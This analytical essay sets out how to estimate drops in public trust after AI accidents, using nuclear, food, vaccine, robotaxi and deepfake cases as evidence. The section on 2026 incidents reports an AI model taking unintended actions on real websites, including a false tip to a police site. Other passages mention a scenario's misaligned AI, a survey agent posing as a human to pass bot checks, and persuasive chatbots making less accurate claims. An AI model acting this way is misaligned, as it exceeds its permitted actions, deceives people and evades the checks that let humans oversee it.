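An accident or a leaked memo can change opinion within days, while layoffs spread over months. For each trust shock, the modeler needs to estimate how far trust falls, how long it takes to recover, and how much of the distrust spreads to uninvolved companies. AI has no well-measured trust shock yet, so most of the evidence comes from other technologies.

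### Bad news and good news

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He gave 103 college students 45 hypothetical news events about the management of a large nuclear plant in their community, some meant to raise trust and others to lower it. The students rated each event from 1 (a very small effect on their trust) to 7 (a very powerful one). The bad events got much higher ratings. The only good event with a substantial effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

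The study probably exaggerates the difference, because Slovic didn't match the good and bad events for size. Falsifying safety records is a bigger event than holding an open day. The students were also predicting their own reactions. But the asymmetry is plausible even without the experiment, because an accident happens on a particular day and makes the news, while a year without accidents doesn't make the news.

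*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) tested the asymmetry in two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, and found evidence that people's response depends on both the type of news and their initial trust in the industry. The 59 percent of Americans who already lack confidence in AI companies may dismiss good news, but they also have less trust to lose after an accident.

In a model, a bad event should therefore lower trust more than a good event of similar size raises it, and most of the recovery should come with time. But the citizens' board suggests that outsiders who can stop a project may restore trust when reassurance doesn't. The accord that AI companies signed in September mainly commits them to police themselves, so in the model it shouldn't restore much trust.

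### How small events become large ones

Few people, if any, will die from the radiation released at Three Mile Island, but the accident cost the nuclear industry an enormous amount. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain such mismatches between harm and reaction. In its account, news of an event passes through "stations", including scientists, regulators, journalists, activists and friends, and each station strengthens or weakens the signal before passing it on. People then decide what the event means, and their reactions can lead to lost sales, lawsuits and new rules. The process can also make a danger seem smaller than it is. Smoking and indoor radon, for example, kill many people without causing much alarm.

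An event's effect depends partly on what people think it reveals about the future. A train wreck can kill dozens of people and change few opinions, because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great concern if people conclude that nobody really controls the technology. Kasperson and colleagues also list events that need not injure anyone, such as officials resigning on grounds of conscience, which may lead the public to conclude that managers are hiding the risks. The leaked memo in *AI 2027* is this type of event, so the scenario can reasonably give it a large effect even though Agent-4 has not yet hurt anybody.

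Heavy news coverage can also increase fear, even if the coverage is balanced, and public disputes between experts make people doubt that anyone understands the danger. Such doubt would be a particular problem for AI, because AI experts disagree publicly on so many questions.

This approach is weak because it can explain nearly any outcome afterward. A 2022 review that Kasperson co-wrote, *The social amplification of risk framework*, describes it as a conceptual framework, not a theory. The framework gives the writer a useful checklist but no numbers. Before deciding how an accident affects the plot, the writer can record whether the system was unfamiliar, whether anyone concealed the problem and whether experts disagreed about it. Two accidents with the same answers should then get similar shocks.

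### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviewed more than forty polls from the following months. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point shortly after it. By August their lead was back up to 19 points, so it had recovered almost three quarters of the drop in under five months.

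The commission investigating the accident published its report in late October, which put the accident back in the news. Opponents outnumbered supporters in two polls that autumn, and by January 1980 supporters led by only 12 points, having regained less than half of the ground they had lost. A scenario writer who includes an investigation or a trial should therefore add a second, smaller shock on the day of the report or verdict.

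A modeler can easily overestimate a shock by choosing the wrong baseline. Gallup found that 45 percent of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area in 1976, and 60 percent did in April 1979, days after the Three Mile Island accident. Most of that 15-point rise apparently happened before the accident. Harris had already found 56 percent opposed in October 1978, and when CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the question after the accident, they found virtually no change.

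The accident also had little effect on whether people thought nuclear plants were safe, even though it made them much less willing to build new ones. The share who called the plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points between October and April, to 30 percent. This suggests that after an AI accident, opinion on data centers could shift sharply while trust in the companies barely changed. The Annenberg survey found that pattern this summer without any accident.

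Most people accused Metropolitan Edison, which owned the Three Mile Island plant, of concealing the danger. They judged the regulator much less harshly, with 44 percent rating it positively and 41 percent negatively. Even so, the share who wanted operations cut back until stricter rules were in place rose from 40 percent in 1976 to 66 percent after the accident, then fell to 55 percent in 1980. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes how federal regulators tightened inspections, set new training standards and overhauled licensing.

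The American nuclear industry was already slowing before the Three Mile Island accident, so its stall is weak support for treating the accident as a warning about AI, as *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* does. In a 2011 essay on whether the accident caused the industry's decline, Jonathan Koomey shows that utilities were ordering very few new reactors by the time it happened. They eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and about 40 percent of all cancellations came before 1979, the year of the accident. Growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7 percent a year to about 3 percent, which left utilities with far more capacity than they needed, and interest rates then rose to about 20 percent. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, add that nuclear power also faced serious economic obstacles worldwide before the Fukushima accident.

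Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, disagree, arguing that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and stifled innovation. The accident may well have prevented a later revival, and Koomey accepts that it made some unfinished reactors slower and more expensive to build. But it can't explain why orders had dried up before it happened. A modeler who blamed the accident for the industry's whole decline would greatly overestimate the effect a similar accident could have on AI, where investors are competing to build more capacity.

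### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 was far worse, and its fallout reached much of Europe. Renn's *Public responses to Chernobyl* reports that British support for expanding nuclear power fell from 34 percent in March to 18 percent in May. In West Germany, support for the domestic nuclear program fell from 52 percent in 1982 to 29 percent shortly after the accident, though some of that fall may have happened before 1986. German support recovered by nearly 10 points but was still well below its old level a year later. In the United States, which the fallout hardly touched, opposition rose by only 5 points.

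After Chernobyl, more than 70 percent of Germans wanted to ban or at least freeze nuclear energy. Only 15 percent expected the fallout to harm their own health, so fear for their own safety doesn't explain why so many turned against nuclear power. Renn thinks part of the reason was anger at the official response. German states set different limits for contaminated milk, agencies used different units of radiation, and people directed their frustration at their own country's reactors. A muddled response to an AI accident abroad could similarly turn people against AI companies at home.

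Recovery did not always continue once it had begun. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* followed a sample of Dutch citizens from two months before the accident to nineteen months after it. They became more hostile to nuclear energy at first, and their attitudes had softened by the sixth month, but by the end of 1987 they were more antinuclear than ever. A researcher who stopped after six months would have concluded that the shock was fading.

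Researchers still disagree about Chernobyl's long-term effect on American opinion of nuclear power. Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* argues that the accident turned ambivalence into firm opposition, which hardly changed up to a 1999 poll in which 60 percent opposed new plants. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that Rosa also found that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, largely in step with the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. If one expert can read long-running polls both ways, estimates of a shock's effect after ten years deserve little weight. American opinion did eventually recover, and Bisconti's *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* found 72 percent in favor of nuclear energy, compared with about half four decades earlier. But so much else changed in that time that the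 recovery is weak evidence of how long a shock lasts.

The polling network WIN-Gallup interviewed people in many countries within a month of the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and reported that worldwide support for nuclear energy had fallen from 57 to 49 percent. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analyzes answers from 23,331 people in 41 countries, excluding Japan. Support fell further in countries that were closer to Japan and in countries that were building new reactors. Press freedom and dependence on nuclear power made no significant difference. The researchers think construction mattered because it had already made nuclear power a live political issue. If so, places with data centers under construction might react most strongly to an AI accident.

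A weakness of the Fukushima figures is that they rely on people's memory of what they thought before the accident, because the pollsters had no earlier survey to compare with. The Dutch study found that how much people said they had changed their minds was only weakly related to how much they actually had.

Governments also reacted very differently to the Fukushima accident. Germany closed its oldest reactors and decided to abandon nuclear power by 2022, while Britain kept planning new plants. In the United States, support for nuclear power fell from 62 percent in 2010 to 44 percent over roughly the next five years. Gallup attributes this mostly to cheap oil and gas, even though the accident happened during that period.

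### Food, personal data, vaccines and robotaxis

Genetically modified (GM) food lost public support in Europe without any accident. In the late 1990s, worrying but unpublished research set off heavy media coverage. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* cites a study that found people saw more risk and less benefit in GM food as coverage increased. When coverage declined, people saw less risk again, but they continued to see little benefit for at least another year. Europeans distrusted both the biotechnology companies and the regulators, who had recently mishandled mad cow disease. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004.

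The United States had a more concrete scandal in 2000, when a GM corn that regulators had approved only for animals turned up in taco shells. Manufacturers recalled hundreds of products, but farmers kept planting other GM crops, which soon dominated American corn and soybean production. Existing distrust of regulators is a more likely explanation for the difference between the two continents than the size of the triggering event.

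A scandal can reduce trust in a company without reducing use of its product. In March 2018, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of people from Facebook. Ponemon Institute surveys found that the share of users who believed Facebook was committed to protecting their personal information fell from 79 percent in 2017 to 28 percent after the news. But the number of people who used the site daily rose from 1.40 billion at the end of 2017 to 1.52 billion a year later. American regulators fined the company $5 billion in 2019, and it continued to operate much as before. An AI company could also keep its subscribers after a scandal.

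Regulators can cause a shock to public trust by taking precautions. In April 2021, American health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine for ten days after six of the almost seven million recipients developed a rare type of blood clot. In YouGov's polling, the share of Americans who thought the vaccine was safe fell from 52 to 37 percent. Views of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which use a different technology, hardly changed. A month earlier, France and several other European countries had briefly suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over similar reports. The share of French people who considered it unsafe rose by 18 points to 61 percent. In Britain, which didn't suspend it, 77 percent still thought it was safe. The British had other reasons to like a vaccine from Oxford, but the contrast suggests that an official pause can alarm people more than the underlying reports do.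 An emergency order against an AI developer could have the same effect.

Robotaxis are the closest of these cases to AI, since software drives the car. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise halted its service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

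The accident destroyed Cruise, but its rival Waymo kept expanding. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 and was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week by that October. National opinion didn't visibly change. In annual surveys by the motoring organization AAA, 68 percent of American drivers said they were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2023, and 66 percent did in early 2024. California acted against Cruise within a month of the accident, so a regulator may not need a shift in national opinion before it imposes a binding constraint on one developer.

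### Which shocks last

| Event | Fall | Recovery | Whom people blamed | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States | Lead for new plants fell 25 points | 72% regained by August, 44% by January | The plant's owner | Stricter inspections and training |
| Chernobyl, West Germany | Support fell 23 points | Less than half regained in a year | Officials and domestic nuclear power | Limits on milk and fresh food |
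| Fukushima, worldwide | Support fell 8 points | Not measured | Varied by country | Phaseout in Germany, little change in Britain |
| GM food, Europe | Perceived benefits fell | More than a year | Companies and regulators | No new approvals for almost six years |
| Cambridge Analytica, Facebook users | Belief in its commitment to privacy fell 51 points | Use never fell | Facebook | $5 billion fine |
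| Johnson & Johnson pause, United States | Belief in its safety fell 15 points | Not measured | One vaccine | Ten-day pause |
| Cruise, United States | None visible nationally | None needed | Cruise | Permits suspended |

These cases use different questions, so the table can't rank the shocks precisely. It does suggest some reasons why a shock might last.

Renn argues that shocks have lasting effects where many people were undecided beforehand. He compares committing to an opinion to an inoculation, because people who already support a technology can usually explain away an accident, while the undecided use it to choose a side. After Three Mile Island, opinion in West Germany, France and Britain returned to normal within a year, but Spain and Italy, where many people had been undecided, remained more skeptical. If he is right, trust in AI is vulnerable to lasting damage, because about half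 of Americans still say AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

The exceptions are a reason for caution. Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports sizable increases in opposition in Canada and Sweden, so an accident can have a strong immediate effect even far from where it happens. Renn expected Chernobyl to have little long-term effect in the United States, but later evidence on this is mixed.

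People also seem to forgive a technology they think they need. In 1979, an oil crisis made nuclear power look necessary, and Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* argues that support for new plants didn't drop until three years later, when energy was no longer a public concern. This conflicts with the immediate drop in the Harris poll, although need could still explain why so much of the support came back. GM food offered European shoppers no benefit they could notice, so they had little reason to accept even a small risk. Responses to AI could follow either pattern. A nurse who relies on it to write up her notes may overlook a scandal that confirms her unemployed brother's worst fears.

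An accident may do less damage to an industry when people can blame one company or product and switch to another. Regulators could take Cruise's robotaxis off the road and leave Waymo's running, and patients worried about one vaccine could choose another. If Cruise had been the only company running robotaxis, its accident might have set back the whole technology. The same could happen in scenarios such as *AI 2027*, where one developer is far ahead and the public can't switch its trust to an equally capable rival.

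All of these cases are famous, however, and an event usually becomes famous because people reacted to it. A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975 was a serious accident, but few people outside the industry remember it. *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, cites a count of more than 370 incidents involving AI and algorithms that the press reported in roughly three years up to 2022. Hardly any of them became widely known. A modeler who gave every AI incident the effect of Three Mile Island would greatly overestimate the public's reaction.

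Researchers should estimate separately how often incidents become famous and how much the famous ones change trust. Suppose a scenario includes 100 serious incidents, of which 5 become famous and lower trust by 10 points each, while the rest have no effect. The average effect is half a point, but no single incident has that effect. Trust would stay stable for long periods and then drop suddenly. To estimate from history the proportion of incidents that become famous, researchers should choose incidents by a measure of harm set in advance, such as deaths or financial losses, and only then look up the polls.

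### When one AI system fails

Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies, with a total of 3,724 people, to test whether people who hear about one AI failure expect other AI systems to fail too. In the first study, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate benefits in Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same size in a nationally representative sample and in a sample of technology workers.

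The reason seems to be that people think algorithms are all alike. When the researchers told people that different contractors had trained the algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common, the gap disappeared. It also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. Knowing more about AI made no difference. After a rival's accident, an AI company could therefore explain how its own systems differ. The explanation would be less convincing if both companies trained their systems in much the same way, or if both products ran on the same model.

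In another of the studies, people who had read about a failure rated the chance of a similar one at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. The way people describe an accident could therefore change how far the distrust spreads. Every developer may suffer if people say that "AI" deleted the hospital's records, but if they blame one company for cutting corners, its rivals may escape, as Waymo did. Longoni and colleagues also cite research showing that people judge a brand less harshly when an algorithm causes harm than when a person does. An AI accident might therefore hurt the responsible company less, and its competitors more, than an ordinary corporate scandal would.

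Distrust can also spread through the courts. The retailer Best Buy used another firm's algorithm to limit the goods each customer could return, and the algorithm wrongly banned many people. The resulting lawsuit also named other companies that had automated their refund policies.

The experiments don't directly measure how much trust an AI failure destroys. In the closest study, 200 people read that an algorithm or a person had failed at monitoring child abuse for a police department. They then rated their trust in a different department that used an algorithm or a person for the same job. Trust averaged 2.52 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person on a 7-point scale, a very large gap. But everyone in the study read about a failure before giving a rating. Many people might dislike the idea of an algorithm monitoring child abuse anyway, so the failure may account for only part of the gap.

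How much an accident damages trust depends on the type of mistake as well as the harm. *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) quotes the summary of experiments on how people judge AI from its successes and failures. People assumed that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI, so they were too pessimistic about an AI after it failed at something easy for humans. An AI agent that orders 4,000 birthday cakes for an office party might therefore damage trust more than one that makes a subtle and much more expensive error in a tax return.

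### The AI incidents of 2026

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites, during evaluations and internal use. In one case in July, reported by *Fortune*, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little direct harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Features like an unfamiliar system, a murder investigation and a late disclosure can make a small incident widely known.

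No poll shows that the disclosure of the false tip affected public trust in AI. The latest readings from the main surveys of trust, Pew's in February and Annenberg's in the summer, came before the disclosure. YouGov asked about AI company leaders afterward, on November 13, but there is no earlier reading to compare it with. The evidence on salience is slightly better, because the midterms took place about a month after the disclosure and AI still had little influence on votes. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points before the public knew about the tip, so the tip can't have caused that rise.

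Even a well-timed survey could miss a small effect. If a pollster questions 1,300 people before an incident and another 1,300 afterward, chance alone can produce a difference of nearly 4 points. The false tip could have reduced trust by 2 points without anyone being able to tell. Monthly polls about trust would help by providing a baseline before the next incident.

The yearly trend limits how large these small shocks could be. Trust in businesses' use of AI fell by 4 points between 2025 and 2026, and fear of job loss may account for much of that. Even if incidents caused the whole drop, at most four could have lastingly lowered trust by 1 point each, unless good news offset some of the loss. Most reported incidents must have had almost no effect on national trust.

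*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed users with its hostile behavior, predicts that further scares will shift public opinion, citing two prominent skeptics who became more worried about AI. The essay also warns that opinion could polarize, as it did over climate change. There was some sign of this after the Three Mile Island accident, when the share of Americans who were neutral about the antinuclear movement fell by 9 points but the share sympathetic to it rose by only 4. An AI incident could therefore harden opinion on both sides without changing average trust much.

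### Ranges for the model

A 20-point fall in support means something different for a popular technology than for an unpopular one. It therefore makes sense to calculate what share of its supporters each technology lost, and apply that share to the people who still trust AI companies:

fall in trust = share of supporters lost × share who trust the companies now

Fukushima reduced the share of people worldwide who supported nuclear power by about 14 percent, from 57 to 49 percent. Chernobyl reduced support by 44 percent in West Germany and 47 percent in Britain. At most 41 percent of Americans have confidence in AI companies, and the same proportional declines from 41 percent would be about 6, 18 and 19 points.

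The central value in the table is the smallest of these because famous cases exaggerate the usual effect. The low value is zero because the Cruise accident had no visible effect on national opinion. These values apply to accidents and scandals that dominate the national news for weeks. An ordinary incident such as the false tip should have a central value of zero and a high value of 1 point.

The model needs a separate estimate for salience. The central value can come from this spring's 8-point rise in concern about war in the Middle East, most of which had faded by July. The high value can come from the September 11 attacks, which reduced concern about the economy by 19 points, so concern about terrorism presumably rose by at least that much.

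| Response to a major accident or scandal | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in trust in AI companies | 0 points | 6 points | 19 points |
| Rise in salience of AI | 0 points | 8 points | 19 points |
| Recovery time for trust | 5 months | 15 months | No recovery during the scenario |
| Recovery time for salience | 2 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Fall in trust in other AI companies, as a share of the fall for the company responsible | 0% | 50% | 100% |

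The low estimate of trust's recovery time comes from the first months after Three Mile Island. The central estimate is longer because less than half of the lost support had returned nine months after that accident, or a year after Chernobyl in West Germany. For the spread across companies, the low end of the range is based on the Cruise case, which hardly affected Waymo, and the high end on a food scare that Kasperson and colleagues describe. After Switzerland recalled one of its cheeses because of bacteria, worldwide consumption of that type fell by more than 25 percent, and French producers lost sales too. The central value for spread is the midpoint of the range, because no study supplies a better one.

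Pew's question is about companies in general, so the 6-point fall already includes the spread from one company to the others. A modeler needs the last row only to track companies separately. Suppose ten companies start with equal trust and the spread is 50 percent, so each of the others loses half as much trust as the company responsible. An average fall of 6 points then means a fall of about 11 points for the company responsible and about 5.5 for each of the others.

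Based on these values, the leak in *AI 2027* seems somewhat stronger than a typical famous scandal but still plausible, because it would have to raise salience by about 13 points. The recovery is harder to believe. A 6-point fall in trust would lower OpenBrain's net approval by about 12 points, from nearly minus 40 to about minus 52. At the central rate, only 2 or 3 of those points would return by March 2028, when the slowdown ending puts net approval at about minus 20. The slowdown itself, or something the scenario doesn't mention, would have to raise net approval by about 30 points in five months.

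If takeoff takes less than a year, the modeler can treat the loss of trust as permanent, because most of the loss would remain when politics stops mattering. Public attention could still rise and fall, so an accident in the month before a decision might influence it more than a worse one six months earlier. If takeoff takes five years or more, trust would have time to recover between accidents, and the number of accidents would matter as much as the size of the worst one.

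## Estimating the effect of synthetic media

Synthetic media is text, images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. It can lower trust in AI companies, but it can also protect them from losing trust. A man who sends his savings to a scammer using a clone of his daughter's voice may resent the companies that made voice cloning cheap. But fakes also make people doubt the news in general, so they will react less to a report of a real accident. A company can exploit that doubt by calling genuine evidence fake. AI can also argue for or against the companies with millions of people at once. Because these effects work in different directions, a modeler can't treat synthetic media as a fixed yearly loss of trust.

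### Harm from fakes

*Seeing is no longer believing*, by Gauttier and Blanco, reports that an employee in Hong Kong transferred $25 million because he believed his company's directors had ordered it on a video call. The directors on the call were deepfakes, which are realistic AI imitations of real people. Most fakes do far less damage. In May 2023, for example, a fake image of smoke at the Pentagon moved the American stock market by only 0.29 percent.

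Such cases lower trust in AI companies only if people blame the companies. The Hong Kong firm may mostly blame the criminals or its own security staff. Fake sexual images are probably the clearest grievance, because they harm the person depicted even if nobody thinks they are real, and that person may be able to find out which app produced them. But there seems to be no study of how much any kind of fake lowers trust in the company whose system made it.

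Labeling fakes probably won't remove the grievance. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), most participants relied on a deepfake when judging whether someone was guilty, even after an explicit warning that it was fake. The framing of the task may explain part of this. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* describes a similar result in the United States and the Netherlands. People who liked a politician thought less of them after seeing a deepfake, while those who already disliked the politician hardly changed their ratings. The fakes did not change viewers' wider political beliefs. By analogy, a fake video of an AI executive would mostly affect the minority who still trust the companies, and might damage the executive's reputation without changing what people think of AI.

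The modeler can treat harmful fakes like other incidents. An ordinary fake gets a central effect of zero, and one that dominates the news for weeks gets the values for a major scandal. Adding a separate yearly fall in trust for fakes would count some of the harm twice, because the starting polls already include people who dislike AI because of fakes.

### Fakes in elections

*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes this election year* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, May 2024) warned voters about both deepfakes and politicians who would call real recordings fake. No fake is known to have decided that year's presidential election. This is weak evidence that fakes had no effect, because it would be very hard to detect that a fake had changed a few thousand votes in a close state. A researcher would need to know who saw the fake and how they would have voted without seeing it.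 Few voters in the 2026 midterms named AI as the main influence on their vote, but this is also weak evidence, because a voter deceived by a fake would presumably name some other reason.

Experiments give some reason to expect synthetic media to have a modest effect. Nieman Lab reports a study of 5,750 people which concluded that deepfakes threaten political knowledge, but not much more than older kinds of misinformation do. A campaign that wants to mislead people can also crudely edit a real video or give it a false caption. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler note in *Beyond Credibility* that these simpler fakes are more common than deepfakes.

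In a model of trust, whether people think a fake changed an election result matters more than whether it did. If the losing side in 2028 believes it lost the presidency because of a deepfake, AI companies could face a major scandal even if the fake changed no votes.

### Doubt about the news

In 2018, BuzzFeed released a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Halfway through, the video reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is doing the voice. In a British experiment two years later, 2,005 people watched either the full video or one of two clips that left out the reveal. Leaving it out made no real difference to how many people believed Obama had said the insult (about 16 percent with the clips and 17 percent with the full video), but it made more people unsure. About 36 percent of those who saw a clip didn't know whether Obama had ever used the insult, compared with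 27.5 percent of those who saw the full video.

Unsure viewers also had less trust in news on social media. The extra uncertainty lowered average trust by only about 0.015 points on a four-point scale, though people often cite this result as evidence that deepfakes erode trust. No group watched an unrelated video, so it's also possible that the reveal raised trust slightly and the clips had no effect.

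Later experiments haven't found much more. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians who dismiss a true story as fake make people trust the media less. In four experiments, trust in the media was no lower than when the politician stayed silent. In a fifth, it was 0.12 standard deviations lower than when the politician apologized. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and researchers in this field call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.) The apology may have raised trust in the media by confirming that the story was true.

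A single exposure to a fake is a poor test of what years of exposure might do. Talk about fakes could also matter more than the fakes themselves, since people rarely encounter deceptive information but hear a great deal about it (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023). A modeler who includes this effect should use it to weaken the public's reaction to news, rather than subtract it from trust in AI companies. Someone who no longer believes the news will discount both a report that an AI system is dangerous and a report that the company has fixed it.

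The British experiment gives a rough upper limit. Among people who saw a clip, 64 percent were sure of their answer, compared with 72.5 percent of those who saw the full video, a relative drop of about 12 percent. If fakes made people that much less sure about all news, and everyone who was unsure about a story ignored it, trust shocks would be roughly a tenth smaller. The central value should be zero, because nobody has shown that the uncertainty spreads beyond the fake itself.

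### Calling real evidence fake

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that a guilty person gets from the existence of fakes. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured this benefit in five experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others read an invented response calling the story fake. In one version the politician said that nobody can tell what is true anymore, and in the other the politician accused opponents of a smear.

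When people had read about the scandal in text, both responses raised support for the politician, the appeal to uncertainty by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who would not support the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Even voters from the other party became more supportive.

When people had watched the scandal on video, calling the video a deepfake did not detectably increase support for the politician in three of four comparisons. The exception was the response that attacked opponents in the November 2022 experiment, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then, only 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in early 2021, so the claim may have become more believable. The experiment also took place just after the midterms, when voters may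 have been more partisan.

*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) did find an effect for video. In early 2024, the researchers showed 182 people, mostly German students, a real clip of an American politician slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology. But the apology admitted the offense, so much of the gap may be due to the confession lowering the rating. Only about a sixth of the gap came from people believing that the video was fake.

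It's also unclear how much of the dividend depends on AI. When Schiff and colleagues compared the claim of fakery with a simple denial, the difference in support was small enough to be due to chance. Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes, and those denials may have gained them nearly as much support.

For an AI accident, the best guide is how many people stop believing the evidence. In the last of the American experiments, 44 percent of those who saw no response believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 35 or 36 percent of those who read a claim of fakery. Belief therefore fell by about a fifth. (Earlier experiments, with a vaguer question, found no clear effect on belief.) If an AI company denied a leaked document and the trust shock shrank in proportion, a 6-point fall would become:

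6 points × (1 − 0.2) = 4.8 points

The discount should apply only when the public depends on a document or recording that the company can dispute. It should not apply when a hospital loses its patient records, for example, because the hospital can prove the loss without a video. Video of an accident should get a central discount of zero, although this may change as deepfakes become more familiar.

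A false denial can also hurt a company later, much as the accusation of withholding video hurt Cruise. If investigators in a scenario confirm evidence that a company has called fake, the writer should restore the part of the shock that the denial removed and add a second shock for the lie.

### Persuasion by AI

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to move them toward a particular position, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group.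 For an earlier version of GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month.

The model's instructions and its training for persuasion mattered more than its size. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than 1 point. The researchers estimated that ten times more computing power would add about 1.6 points. With special training, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a leading model from 2024. Critics of AI companies could therefore use persuasive AI too, and so could a foreign government that wanted to help or hurt those companies.

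AI can also persuade people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking with AI models about real British petitions made people more likely to sign them. Signing takes very little effort, but many signatures could still attract politicians' attention.

These results don't mean that AI could raise trust in its makers by 12 points, because the researchers paid people to have the conversation and nobody argued the other side. People who ignore a company's advertising may not spend nine minutes discussing its safety record with a chatbot. Warnings may also reduce the effect, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found. But the many Americans who see as much good as harm in AI may be easier to persuade about AI companies than about long-running disputes such as the minimum wage,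 one of the issues in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026).

A modeler can estimate the effect on the whole country as follows:

lasting change in trust = share of adults reached × immediate effect × share of the effect that remains

Suppose a company's chatbot defends the company to half of all adults, each conversation raises trust by 10 points, and 40 percent of the effect remains after a month. Trust would rise by 5 points at first and would still be 2 points higher after a month. This treats a point on the agreement scale as a point in a trust poll, which is only roughly right. If critics reached as many people with equally good arguments, the two campaigns would cancel out. The central value should therefore be zero, with a range from minus 2 to plus 2 points. The immediate effect matters more if the campaign takes place just before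 an election or an important vote.

A company that tried this would also risk a scandal. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. If a whistleblower revealed that the company had trained its chatbot to mislead users about its own safety, the loss of trust could easily exceed 2 points.

### Surveys that AI can answer

AI may also distort the polls that measure trust. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that fills in online surveys while posing as a person. It made deliberate typing errors, remembered its earlier answers and adapted its vocabulary to an invented level of education. It passed 99.8 percent of the standard checks that pollsters use to catch careless respondents and bots. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such agents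 could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls taken before the 2024 election, each with about 1,600 respondents.

Those polls were nearly tied, so a small shift could change which side led. Trust in AI companies is not close to an even split, and a modeler cares more about the level than about which side is ahead. In a survey of 1,300 people in which 59 percent lack confidence in the companies, lowering that figure to 54 percent would take about 120 extra respondents, all expressing confidence, who would make up 8 or 9 percent of the enlarged sample.

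Researchers disagree about whether real surveys contain that many. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested seven platforms in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. The share of respondents who failed at least one AI check ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4 percent in person. A study that Prolific funded flagged fewer than 1 percent of responses from 12 companies, but about 16 percent from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders examine its detection tool.

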